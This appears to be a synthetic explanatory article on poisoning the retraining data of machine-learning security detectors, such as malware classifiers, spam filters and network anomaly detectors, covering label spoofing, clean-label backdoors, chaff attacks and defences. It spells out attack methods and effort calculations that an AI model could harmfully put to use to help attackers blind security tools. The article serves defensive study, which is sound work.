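# Poisoning of security detectors through their retraining data

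## How security detectors come to learn from attackers' data

Security detectors, such as malware classifiers, spam filters and intrusion detectors, sort files, messages or network traffic into harmful and harmless. Many use machine learning. Developers gather examples, label each one malicious or benign, and fit a model that extends the pattern to new items. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by adding samples or altering existing ones. The earliest such attacks targeted security tools. NIST traces the first to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for network worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Detectors are a natural target because their developers must keep supplying them with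 fresh data, and some of that data comes from the people the detectors are meant to stop.

### Why detectors need retraining

A detector becomes less accurate if nobody updates it, because the data it is used on grows less like the data it was trained on. This is usually called concept drift. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for malware detection, points out that ordinary developers keep adding features to their apps while malware authors rework theirs to look more like harmless ones.

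The decline can be quick. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on one year of Android apps and saw its F1 score fall from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) The decline gets worse over longer periods. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained standard models on the first two years. One of them, the decision-tree method LightGBM, scored 0.975 on unseen apps from those two years and 0.472 on apps from 2018 onwards. The drop came entirely from missed malware, which rose from 1.7% to 64.1%, while false alarms fell. The size of the drop depends a good deal on the dataset. On an older one that ends in 2018, LightGBM fell only from 0.86 to 0.68.

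Using different properties of the app does not help much. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested LightGBM on static features (read from the file without running it), records of the app's behaviour in a sandbox, and graphs of which function calls which. On the most distant years, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.36 with static features, from 0.85 to 0.25 with behaviour records, and from 0.92 to 0.30 with graphs. Combining all three still left F1 at 0.48.

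Regular updates fix most of this problem. In a seven-year test by Chen and colleagues, a classifier without updates missed 38% of malware on average. With monthly updates, the best earlier method missed 14% and their own method missed 9%. Vendors therefore retrain their detectors, adding new data each time.

### One monthly round

Suppose a vendor retrains a file classifier once a month. Each round starts with **collection**. The next training set comes from a stream of new files, traffic or messages called the *training feed*, which a vendor can rarely fill alone. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that a satisfactory classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, and that harmless programs are especially hard to cover because software exists in so many versions and custom builds. Vendors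 therefore rely on crowdsourced feeds. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines at once, describes its founding idea as a trade in which anyone could submit a suspicious file and get a report, and antivirus companies got new samples in return. VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that paying customers may also receive the submitted files. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its threat model on this arrangement, since an attacker can submit files as an ordinary user and subscribers then collect them.

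An attacker can add data to the training set of a mail or network traffic detector just by sending messages or packets, without using a submission form. NIST gives the example of industrial plants, where operators often retrain detectors on data from the running plant.

**Feature extraction** turns each file into a list of numbers. Haque and colleagues recorded which permissions, calls to sensitive Android functions and hard-coded network addresses occur in each app's files. That gave 9.69 million possible yes-or-no features, which they cut to 4,561. Whoever writes the file influences these values. But the pipeline may drop a file if extraction fails. Kamol and colleagues discarded every app for which any of their extraction methods failed, which left 858,859 of about 1.5 million. A *poisoning sample*, an item that an attacker places in the feed to change what the next model learns, has no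 effect if the pipeline drops it at this step.

**Labelling** every sample by hand is impractical. *DRMD* cites a 2016 estimate that an average company can review 80 samples a day, while Kamol and colleagues put VirusTotal's intake at about 1.8 million a day, of which such a company could review roughly one in 22,500. Most labels therefore come from counting how many antivirus engines flag a sample. Haque and colleagues and Kamol and colleagues both treat an app as benign if no engine flags it and as malware if four or more do, and they discard the rest. Outsiders can influence the count through what they put in the file, and they also have a legitimate way to do so. VirusTotal's *Antivirus Partners* describes a programme in which verified software developers upload their harmless programs, and the vendors of any engines that flag one are told of the false alarm.

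Other detectors get their labels from people. If a mail filter learns from its users' spam reports, anyone with an account can supply labels. If an intrusion detector learns from the notes analysts write when they close an alert, an outsider can choose some of what those analysts review by sending harmless traffic that triggers alerts.

**Selection** determines which samples analysts examine. In *active learning*, the system picks a few new samples for analysts to label, and the *labelling budget* is the number they can label in one round. Chen and colleagues tested a budget of 200 a month, with a selector that picks the samples the classifier is most uncertain about. Other systems use a *drift detector*, which flags samples unlike the data the classifier was trained on. In these systems, selection comes before labelling. An attacker who can make the classifier uncertain about a file, or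 make the file look unlike the training data, can influence which samples the analysts label.

**Training** itself is mostly out of an outsider's reach. Severi and colleagues argue that security companies are risk-averse and either train in-house or keep control of the software when they rent the hardware. Outsiders can instead influence the model through its training data. The vendor's training method matters a little. Chen and colleagues got better results by continuing to train last month's model than by starting from scratch, because this puts more weight on the newest samples. Poisoned samples in the latest batch would also get that extra weight.

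The vendor then **tests** the new model on labelled data that it kept out of training. If that data comes from the same feed, it can also contain crafted samples and false labels, and a poisoned model may pass because its predictions match them. The vendor can avoid this by testing on a *trusted holdout*, which is labelled data kept out of both the feed and training.

On **release**, the new model replaces the old one, and the attacker can test files against it. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2023) compares retraining at fixed intervals with using a monitor that adds up how far current accuracy falls below its past average and triggers retraining once the sum passes a threshold. In principle, such a monitor gives outsiders some influence over timing too, since a burst of hard-to-detect malware would trigger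 the next round of retraining sooner.

### The training set as a formula

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, write the outcome of such a round in one line. With simpler letters it reads:

$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{old}} \cup \{(x, L(x)) : L(x) \neq \bot,\ x \in I \cup P\}$$

$T_{\text{old}}$ is the old training set, $I$ the ordinary intake and $P$ the attacker's poisoning samples. The function $L$ is whatever procedure the vendor uses to label a file $x$. It returns 0 for benign, 1 for malicious, or $\bot$ if the file gets no label and is left out. The new training set $T_{\text{new}}$ is the old one plus each new sample that gets a label, paired with that label. A vendor that keeps only a sliding window of recent samples, as Molina-Coronado and colleagues also tried, would drop the oldest part of $T_{\text{old}}$. The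 *poisoning rate* is the attacker's share of $T_{\text{new}}$. In the training set of 600,000 programs that Severi and colleagues used, a rate of 1% means 6,000 files.

What $x$ really is appears nowhere in the formula. The model learns from $L(x)$, and this leaves an attacker several ways to work.

One way to poison a detector is to get files into its training data with the wrong label. Dolejš and colleagues altered malware until a stand-in model classified it as benign, then added the altered files to the training set of a LightGBM detector. When the files were labelled benign, the share of malware that the detector caught fell from 94.7% to as low as 86.0%. They report that performance stayed stable when the files were labelled malicious, but give no figures. So a file that fools a detector must also be mislabelled to poison it. Much of the fall in detection looks like the effect of a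 stricter cut-off, because false alarms also dropped, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the detector's ability to rank malware above benign files hardly changed (the area under the ROC curve was 0.992 before and after). The trial was also small, using a subset of 12,500 files. Attackers can produce wrong labels by *label spoofing*, which means altering a file so that the labelling source mislabels it.

An attacker can also leave the label correct and change the content of $x$. In this *clean-label attack*, a harmless program is correctly labelled harmless but carries a pattern that the attacker wants the model to associate with harmlessness. NIST uses the term for any attack in which the attacker does not control the labels, and gives malware as a realistic case because outside antivirus engines do the labelling. That definition could also cover label spoofing, in which the attacker has no authority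 over the label but still causes a false one. The two need different defences, since a perfect labeller would stop spoofing but not an attack that uses correctly labelled samples. We therefore use the term here only for attacks in which every sample carries its correct label.

The last remaining way for attackers to influence training is through the condition $L(x) \neq \bot$, which determines which samples enter the training set. Under the counting rule above, new malware that one, two or three engines flag never enters the set, so the next model learns nothing from it. Under a labelling budget, each sample that analysts label takes the place of another, and attackers can exploit this without falsifying any labels.

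### What the attacker is after

An *availability attack* makes the detector less accurate overall, through missed attacks or false alarms, until its owner can no longer rely on it. NIST notes that such attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures because the damage is large.

A *targeted attack* changes a detector's verdict on chosen files without changing its verdicts on others. Yang and colleagues describe attacks that make a detector pass a particular piece of malware as benign, and attacks that make it block a particular company's harmless program, which hurts that company and its users.

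A *backdoor* is a learned rule that makes the model call malware benign when a *trigger* is present, the trigger being a pattern of feature values. Severi and colleagues state the goal in symbols. Let $F$ be the clean classifier, $F_b$ the backdoored one, $X$ ordinary files and $X_b$ malware carrying the trigger. The attacker wants

$$F_b(X) = F(X), \qquad F(X_b) = 1, \qquad F_b(X_b) = 0.$$

Under the first equation, the two classifiers agree on files without the trigger, which makes the attack hard to notice. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and test data. The attacker first plants the pattern in the training data and later adds it to the malware. Targeted attacks and backdoors are usually measured by their *attack success rate*, the share of the attacker's test files that get the verdict the attacker wanted.

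Poisoning differs from *evasion*, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and looks for a version of a file that the model misclassifies. Poisoning takes more work up front, as Severi and colleagues say, but a backdoor can then serve for many different pieces of malware. Retraining can turn evasion into poisoning. If an evasive file enters the feed and the vendor labels it with the verdict it was built to get, it becomes a poisoning sample, whether or not its author intended that.

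### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the settings, which is rarely realistic but is the worst case for a defender. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. The usual gray-box attacker of a security detector knows which features it extracts and has some similar data, but doesn't have the model.

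That attacker trains a *surrogate model* to stand in for the detector, designs the poison against it and hopes that the poison also works on the real detector. The surrogate doesn't have to be very good or be trained on much data. Dolejš and colleagues used one that caught 77% of malware, while the defender's model caught 95%. Severi and colleagues designed a trigger with only 20% of the training data, and it worked nearly as well as one designed with all of it. Knowing which features the detector uses seems to matter more. Dolejš and colleagues also tuned files against a model that reads raw bytes, but only 0.3% of those files fooled their surrogate, which reads extracted features. They attributed this to the mismatch.

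Yang and colleagues drop even that assumption. Their attacker knows nothing about the detector, its features or its data, but can submit a file to the labelling service, see the verdict, change the file and submit it again. Keeping the model secret gives little protection against an attacker who is trying to influence the labels.

### Why the file still has to work

Attack algorithms usually compute feature values, but an attacker has to upload a file. Turning the desired values back into a file is the *inverse-feature-mapping problem*, and often no file with those values exists. Severi and colleagues' Windows dataset describes each program by 2,351 features, but an attacker can edit only 35 of them directly. Most of the features come from hashing, in which the extractor sorts items such as text strings into a fixed number of buckets and counts them. To produce a particular count, an attacker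 would have to work backwards through a function built to prevent that.

Some of those features depend on each other. Adding a writable section to a program raises both the count of writable sections and the count of all sections, so an attacker cannot set the two independently. After removing such features, Severi and colleagues had 17 left, and their backdoor still worked, though less well. Even these cannot take any value, because a file can grow without harm but may break if it has to shrink. They skipped Windows programs that could not take the trigger, but for Android apps they restricted the trigger instead.

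The changed file must also keep its original function. A harmless program must remain harmless, or its label will no longer be correct, and malware must still do its damage, or there is no point in getting it past the detector. This requirement is probably slightly looser for a poisoning sample than for the malware that comes later. Static extraction never runs the program, so a file that parses cleanly and gets the intended label could enter the training set even if it crashes on launch. A pipeline that requires a complete sandbox report, like that of Kamol and colleagues, might well discard it. Email is easier to change, since a sender can add words to a message without breaking anything.

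## Shifting detectors that update themselves on live traffic and mail

In the earliest poisoning research, worm-signature generators learned from traffic that another tool had marked as suspicious, and spam filters learned from labelled mail. Other detectors had no labels and kept a running average of normal traffic. For the simplest of these, we can calculate how much traffic an attacker has to send.

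### Worm signatures

A worm signature is a set of byte strings that a firewall or intrusion detector looks for in network traffic. Researchers wanted to generate signatures automatically because there may be little time between the discovery of a vulnerability and the first exploit for it (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008, *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*). Polygraph, a research system from 2005, gathered suspicious network connections into a pool and extracted the strings they had in common. It targeted polymorphic worms, which rewrite most of their code with every copy but must keep a few bytes that make the exploit work.

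Polygraph's designers expected some harmless connections to end up in the pool by accident, and reported that it still worked when these made up 80% of it. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, found that deliberate noise could stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures when it made up only 50% of the pool. In their attack, each copy of the worm also sends a decoy to the same target. The decoy leaves out the bytes that make the exploit work, but shares a number of random strings with that one copy. Tools that collect suspicious traffic, such as honeypots (machines set up to attract attacks), put both in the pool because both come from the same infected machine, so one decoy per copy is enough to reach 50%.

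The attack exploits how Polygraph tries to separate worms from noise. Polygraph starts with every connection in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose common strings would match the fewest innocent connections. Apart from ordinary protocol text, two copies of the worm share only the exploit's fixed bytes, but a copy and its decoy share more. Suppose, as a simplification, that each byte has the same independent chance $p$ of matching innocent traffic. A signature of $m$ bytes then raises a false alarm with probability $p^m$, so Polygraph merges the pair with the most bytes in common. It therefore merges each worm with its own decoy and produces signatures made of random strings that no other copy contains.

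Being in the pool acts as the label here, so the decoys are mislabeled, and a better way of picking suspicious connections would stop this attack. In the same year James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song, who had designed Polygraph, published attacks in which every poisoning sample really is a worm. One is the "dropped red herring" attack, a clean-label attack described in their paper *Paragraph*, as quoted in Improbable Research's *Dropped red herring attacks* (2014). The attacker puts the same irrelevant features in every early copy of the worm, so the learner adds them to the signature. One type of Polygraph signature matches a connection only if every listed string is present, so later copies can escape by leaving one out.

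Newsome, Karp and Song also suggested adding features of ordinary traffic to worm samples so that the resulting filter would block ordinary traffic, but did not try this on a real system.

### Spam that makes a filter block real mail

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, used a similar idea against SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for example weekly, on all the mail its users receive. The attacker can write the body of a message but has little control over its headers. The attacker's messages are spam and are always labelled as spam in training, so the attack doesn't depend on false reports from users.

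SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score. If $s(w)$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h(w)$ the share of legitimate messages that do, the basic score is

$$P(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}.$$

The filter moves this score towards a default value if it has seen the word only a few times. It then scores a new message from 0 to 1 by combining the scores of up to 150 words, choosing those furthest from the neutral value of 0.5. By default, the filter accepts messages that score up to 0.15, marks those above 0.9 as spam, and marks the rest as "unsure".

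The attacker sends spam full of words that are likely to appear in the victim's real mail. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a product name that occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam has a basic score of 0. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the name, its score rises to 0.95. If those messages also contain a common word that occurs in half the messages of each kind, that word's score rises only from 0.500 to 0.505. The attack therefore has the most effect on rare words, which are often the best evidence that a message is genuine.

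Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the mail of the energy company Enron. One version put an English dictionary of 98,568 words into every attack message. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups and worked better, because people use slang and misspellings that dictionaries leave out. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would probably turn off such a filter and then see all the spam too.

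The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each message is very long. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length, or on how many words one message can affect, would make the attacker send many more messages.

The dictionary version is an availability attack. A targeted version uses shorter messages but requires some knowledge of the mail the attacker wants to block. For example, a contractor might send a client spam containing the names of a rival's company, products and staff, so that the filter blocks the rival's bid. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target messages with a training set of 5,000. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack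 messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

They also tested a defence against this kind of attack. The attack raises the scores of legitimate mail and spam together, so it might change the scores without changing the order of the messages. The defence trained the filter on half the data and used the other half to choose new cut-offs. In the test, it never marked legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But even at a poisoning rate of 1%, it marked almost all spam as unsure, because the scores of the two kinds of mail overlapped too much for new cut-offs to separate them. A second defence, which rejects training messages by their measured effect on the filter, did better against the dictionary attack.

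### How fast an attacker can move an average

Many intrusion detectors learn without labels. An *anomaly detector* builds a model of normal traffic and raises an alarm for anything too far from it. One of the simplest versions treats each web request as a point in space. It averages $n$ past points to get a centre $c$ and accepts a new point $x$ if it lies within a radius $r$ of $c$, $\lVert x - c \rVert \le r$. The detector adds accepted points to the average to keep up with changes in normal traffic.

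Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request $A$ that lies outside the radius. The attacker can send harmless points that the detector accepts, each as far towards $A$ as possible. If $a$ is the unit vector from the original centre towards $A$, the best place for the next point is at the edge, $c + ra$. A point further out would raise an alarm and leave the average unchanged.

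How far this moves the centre depends on the weight of a new point. If each one has a fixed weight of $1/n$, the update is

$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c) = c + \frac{r}{n}\,a.$$

Every attack point moves the centre by $r/n$, and $i$ points move it by $r \cdot i/n$. If the detector instead keeps every point it has ever accepted, the $k$-th attack point has a weight of only $1/(n+k)$. The total shift is then

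$$r\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\approx\; r\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

To find how many points a shift of $D$ radii takes, we solve for $i$. With fixed weights $i = nD$, and with all points kept $i = n(e^D - 1)$. For $n = 1{,}000$ this gives:

| Shift of the centre | Points needed with fixed weight | Points needed if all are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 197 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
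| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,086 |

Shifting the centre by three radii, which would hide an attack four radii from the original centre, takes 3,000 points if the detector discards old points and about 19,100 if it keeps everything. In the second case, each further radius takes about 2.7 times as many points as the one before. The true number for that case is about ten more than the table gives, because the table uses a logarithm that is slightly larger than the exact sum.

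Kloft and Laskov (2010) obtained the same two formulas in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*. Earlier work had covered only detectors that keep all their data, and had reassuringly found that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance the detector is shifted. Kloft and Laskov objected that such a detector adapts more and more slowly, which defeats the purpose of updating it. If the detector keeps a fixed number of points, the effort grows only in proportion to the distance, which they did not consider secure.

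The fixed-weight formula describes a detector that replaces a point at the current centre with each new one. It also holds on average if the detector drops a random old point. Dropping the oldest point, as a sliding window does, is worse for the defender, although Kloft and Laskov treat the case as similar. At first, every attack point replaces a legitimate one near the original centre, which moves the average further than replacing a point near the current centre would. The same calculation for a sliding window gives a shift of 1.7 radii after the first 1,000 points and three radii after about 1,670.

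A detector can also drop whichever old point is closest to the new one. This keeps the remaining points diverse, but in simulations the shift still grew linearly, and with many features it grew faster than $i/n$.

The table also shows that the benefit of keeping all points depends on how far the attacker needs to go. Kloft and Laskov's longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), measured this distance for 20 real web exploits, using normal requests recorded at a German research institute. All the exploits lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the detector's radius. Over such distances the two formulas give nearly the same result, as the first row of the table shows. Keeping all the data would make an attacker's work about 10% harder at most, at least until the detector has built up a long history and $n$ is large.

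In a practical test, they trained a detector on 250 normal requests and tried to get each of the 20 exploits past it by poisoning its training data. The attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the training points to succeed. The attack progressed about half as fast as the fixed-weight formula predicts, partly because a real request can only approximate the ideal attack point.

### When most of the traffic is legitimate

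The calculation so far assumes that the attacker sends all the traffic. Normally other people are using the network too, and their traffic pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov worked out the effect for an attacker who supplies a share $\nu$ of the points. If $D$ is the current shift in radii, the average change at each step is

$$\frac{\nu}{n} - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\,D.$$

The first term is the push from attack points, and the second is the pull from legitimate points, which grows as the centre gets further from where they lie. The two cancel when

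$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

and on average the centre never gets past this point, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the traffic, an attacker can shift the centre by about 0.05 radii. With half, it is one radius. The three-radius shift in the table would take at least 75% of the traffic. A larger $n$ slows the attack but does not change the limit.

For the 20 real exploits, the formula gives a minimum share of 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. Simulations came close to these values. For the most distant exploit, where the predicted minimum was 15.2%, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the closest, it succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. Kloft and Laskov argue that sending this much traffic to a busy site could take too many resources. It would take far fewer on a quiet one, such as an internal server that gets a few hundred requests a day.

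Their model makes some assumptions that help the defender. The detector starts with clean data and a radius that the operator fixes by hand. If the detector also learned its radius from the traffic, an attacker could try to widen it. Legitimate traffic keeps its original average throughout, although operators usually update a detector because normal traffic changes. If that traffic drifted towards the attack, the attacker would not have to shift the detector as far. But the model also assumes that the attacker knows the detector's exact state at all times and can create any point, which probably overstates what real attackers can do.

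### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

The limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ also assumes that the detector keeps learning from all legitimate traffic. In practice, some legitimate points fall outside the radius as the centre moves away from them. The detector then raises false alarms for these points and stops learning from them. These points would pull the centre back most strongly, so the attack speeds up.

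Kloft and Laskov's defence uses these false alarms as a warning. The operator sets a maximum false alarm rate $\alpha$. If the rate goes above it, the operator stops the updates or goes back to an earlier, safe version of the model. An attacker who stays below the maximum can then shift the centre on average by no more than

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

radii. With 5% of the traffic and a maximum false alarm rate of 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector never rejected a legitimate point. So a strict limit on false alarms nearly restores the original guarantee.

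Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. If it is too low, ordinary variation will keep stopping the updates, and if it is too high, the attack may succeed before anyone notices. In the experiments, the detector started with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and Kloft and Laskov found 0.5% to be a reasonable maximum. They suggest storing new traffic, perhaps for a day, until there is enough to estimate the rate, and only then letting the detector learn from it.

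The operator also needs traffic known to be legitimate. Kloft and Laskov measured false alarms on 500 normal requests kept out of the updates, in effect a trusted holdout. If the false alarm rate were measured on live traffic, the attacker's accepted points would make it look lower than it was. An attacker could also deliberately trigger the limit to stop the detector from updating, then wait for it to go out of date.

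These formulas apply only to detectors that measure distance from an average. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the fewest poisoning samples an attacker would need against three other methods, including the one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. It compares these estimates with the number needed for the actual anomalies in standard test datasets.

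### Gradual poisoning of traffic-volume detectors

On the main links of a large network, operators can look for attacks in the amount of traffic rather than its content. One method uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Suppose $y$ lists the current traffic volume on every link, $\mu$ is the average of such lists, and the columns of $P$ are the few directions with the most variation. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm if too much is left over:

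$$\lVert (I - PP^{\mathsf T})(y - \mu) \rVert^2 > q.$$

A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, adds volume to every link on its path and usually produces a large remainder. But if the attacker has already made traffic along that path vary a great deal, PCA will turn one of its "normal" directions towards the path, and much of the flood will no longer appear in the remainder.

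Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied attackers who prepare for a later attack in this way by sending junk traffic, or *chaff*, while the detector is learning. The chaff has to vary, because the detector subtracts the average and so removes any constant stream. Sending an amount $s$ in a random fraction $p$ of the time intervals adds $ps$ to the average traffic and $p(1-p)s^2$ to the variance. For the same total amount of chaff, a few large bursts therefore distort PCA more than many small ones. Bursts in a tenth of the intervals add nine times as much variance as bursts in half of them.

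An early trial by the same group used data from Abilene, a US research network, with 2,016 measurements a week on each of 54 links. A detector trained on clean data missed 4% of attacks. When the attacker increased traffic on the links along the chosen path by an average of 4%, the share of missed attacks doubled. With 10% more traffic, it rose to 24%. In these tests, the attacker could see how busy the network was where the chaff entered it and chose the amounts accordingly. Chaff sent at random times did less damage.

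An increase of 10% in one week might attract attention, so the group also tested a slower attack, which they called Boiling Frog. The attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more each week. Each retraining makes the detector treat slightly more chaff as normal, so the next increase looks less unusual. The slower attack needed much less chaff than poisoning in a single week and took only moderately longer. Comparing each week's model with the previous one could easily miss the attack, because no single step is large. Comparing the new model with a much older one as well would be safer.

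Antidote, the defence that gave the paper its name, replaces PCA with a method from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a minority of bad data cannot move far. Variance is not robust because it squares each deviation, so a few huge bursts can dominate it. The median absolute deviation, which is the median of the measurements' distances from their own median, is more robust. If chaff is present in fewer than half of the intervals, larger bursts cannot push this value up without limit. A detector that picks its normal directions with a robust measure of spread is therefore much harder to turn towards the attacker's path.

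In the group's tests, the robust detector withstood poisoning much better than ordinary PCA and had a significantly lower false alarm rate when poisoned. This protection depends on chaff being present in only a minority of the training data. Chaff that is present most of the time and varies only moderately looks much more like a real change in traffic, and a detector designed to ignore it would also adapt more slowly to real changes.

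The more recent *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth, 2025) plants a backdoor by putting the trigger into benign traffic during training. Existing backdoor defences had difficulty detecting it. The attack teaches the model a pattern rather than shifting an average, so it does not affect the calculations for a moving centre, and a limit on how far the average can move would not necessarily stop it.

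## Obtaining false labels from antivirus engines, users and analysts

Unlike most of the traffic detectors above, file classifiers need labels, and their developers usually get them from other companies' antivirus engines. An attacker who can change what those engines report can put false labels into a training set without access to it.

### How many verdicts become one label

Most developers count verdicts. Let $k(x)$ be the number of VirusTotal's engines, of which there are more than 70, that flag file $x$. Two thresholds, $a$ and $b$, then decide the label:

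$$L(x) = \begin{cases} 0 \text{ (benign)} & \text{if } k(x) \le a \\ 1 \text{ (malicious)} & \text{if } k(x) \ge b \\ \bot \text{ (left out)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The two large Android datasets described earlier use $a = 0$ and $b = 4$. Other developers are stricter, and Yang and colleagues put the common threshold for malware at about ten engines. Some datasets rely on a single vendor, as Microsoft's public malware classification challenge did. Engines also name a file's likely malware family, and these names often differ between engines. Researchers use a tool called AVClass to reconcile them.

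The counting rule makes it much easier to get a harmless file labelled malicious than to get malware labelled benign. The attacker has to fool only $b$ of the 70 engines in the first case, but in the second has to stop all but $a$ of the engines that detect the malware from flagging it. Suppose $a = 0$, $b = 4$ and 50 engines flag a piece of malware. If the attacker stops 40 of them, the rule still labels the file malicious, and if the attacker stops 48, the file falls between the thresholds and never enters the training set. Raising $b$ makes it harder to get harmless files labelled malicious, but the developer then discards more new malware that few engines recognise yet.

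### Why one engine's mistake spreads

Counting works well if the engines make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of 70 engines has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a particular harmless file. The chance that four or more do so is about

$$\binom{70}{4}(0.001)^4(0.999)^{66} \approx 9 \times 10^{-7},$$

or roughly one in a million. Now suppose three of the engines copy their verdicts from a fourth. Every mistake by the fourth engine then takes the file to the threshold on its own, and the chance rises to at least one in a thousand.

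Vendors had a commercial reason to copy each other's detections, which the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky described in *On the way to better testing*, a 2010 post on its research blog, Securelist. Magazines ordered cheap comparative tests with hundreds of thousands of files, far more than the testers could check by hand. The testers sorted the rest by the reputation of the source and by what other scanners reported. A product could therefore lose marks for correctly ignoring a harmless file that its competitors had flagged.

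In 2009, a German computer magazine tested whether one antivirus engine's false detection would spread to others. It made a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 harmless files and added false detections for ten of them. Ten days later, other companies' products flagged all ten, with up to 14 companies flagging a single file.

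The other ten files could have served as a control group, but Kaspersky's post gives no results for them. Without those results, we can't tell how many detections were copied and how many came from engines that would have found such files suspicious anyway. Kaspersky itself attributed some to aggressive heuristics, which are rules that flag a file for general features rather than a known pattern. Researchers at ESET, a competitor that had not copied the detections, also objected in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the ten labelled files, and that in at least one case a vendor's online scanner had only called them suspicious.

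According to a journalist's article, at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings as the test files. ESET wondered whether somebody had added a rule against files from that compiler. This is the closest the 2010 test came to showing that a detector had generalised from false labels, but the evidence covers only one program, the cause is a guess, and nobody showed that a learned model had changed.

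Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test, which its chief executive Boris Sharov described to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory, said they were clean, and asked how the laboratory's system classified them. Seven products flagged them, and a week later half of all the products did. Dr.Web had never flagged the files, so the false detections spread without a planted verdict. The evidence is Sharov's recollection of an experiment from more than three years earlier, and it too concerns verdicts rather than a trained model.

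Kaspersky and ESET resolved their disagreement in a joint note, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*. They agreed that scanning a file with many engines is a useful first step in analysing it, but that relying on the results to validate samples is likely to mislead. Developers of machine learning datasets now rely on such results for much the same purpose.

### The doctored files of 2012 and 2013

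In the 2010 test, Kaspersky supplied the first false verdict, but an outsider can get one from an engine by adding something the engine recognises as malicious to a harmless file. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test August 2010* (2010) already mentions vendors' cloud databases that seemed to list many clean files as widespread malware.

In the best-documented case, Microsoft's antivirus products began on 7 March 2013 to flag a printer installer, a service program from another printer maker and a small utility as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and took up to eight hours to correct. One day earlier, Microsoft's systems had received hundreds of clean files into which somebody had inserted fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors use to recognise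 malware.

Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, explained that the fragments made the files look like disguised malware, so Microsoft's automated system wrote new signatures for them. At least one signature came from a part of the file that was still clean, so it also matched the untouched original. A partner company copied a signature and raised the same false alarm.

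Microsoft counted about 300 such files between 6 March and 12 April. From 29 April, about 2,000 more arrived. These were junk files built to match existing signatures, and one nearly caused another false alarm. In both waves, the sender submitted the files anonymously through VirusTotal, and many vendors passed them on and wrote detections for them. Two of the junk files reached a test set at AV-Test, a company that compares antivirus products. AV-Test's head, Andreas Marx, found that vendors give samples to aggregators, who share them with testers and other vendors. The testers check the samples they receive but ultimately trust the vendors.

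Microsoft responded with changes specific to this attack. Its system now tried to recognise doctored clean files and wrote only narrow signatures for them, each intended to match a single doctored file. Microsoft also stopped counting detections of such files in favour of its automated rules.

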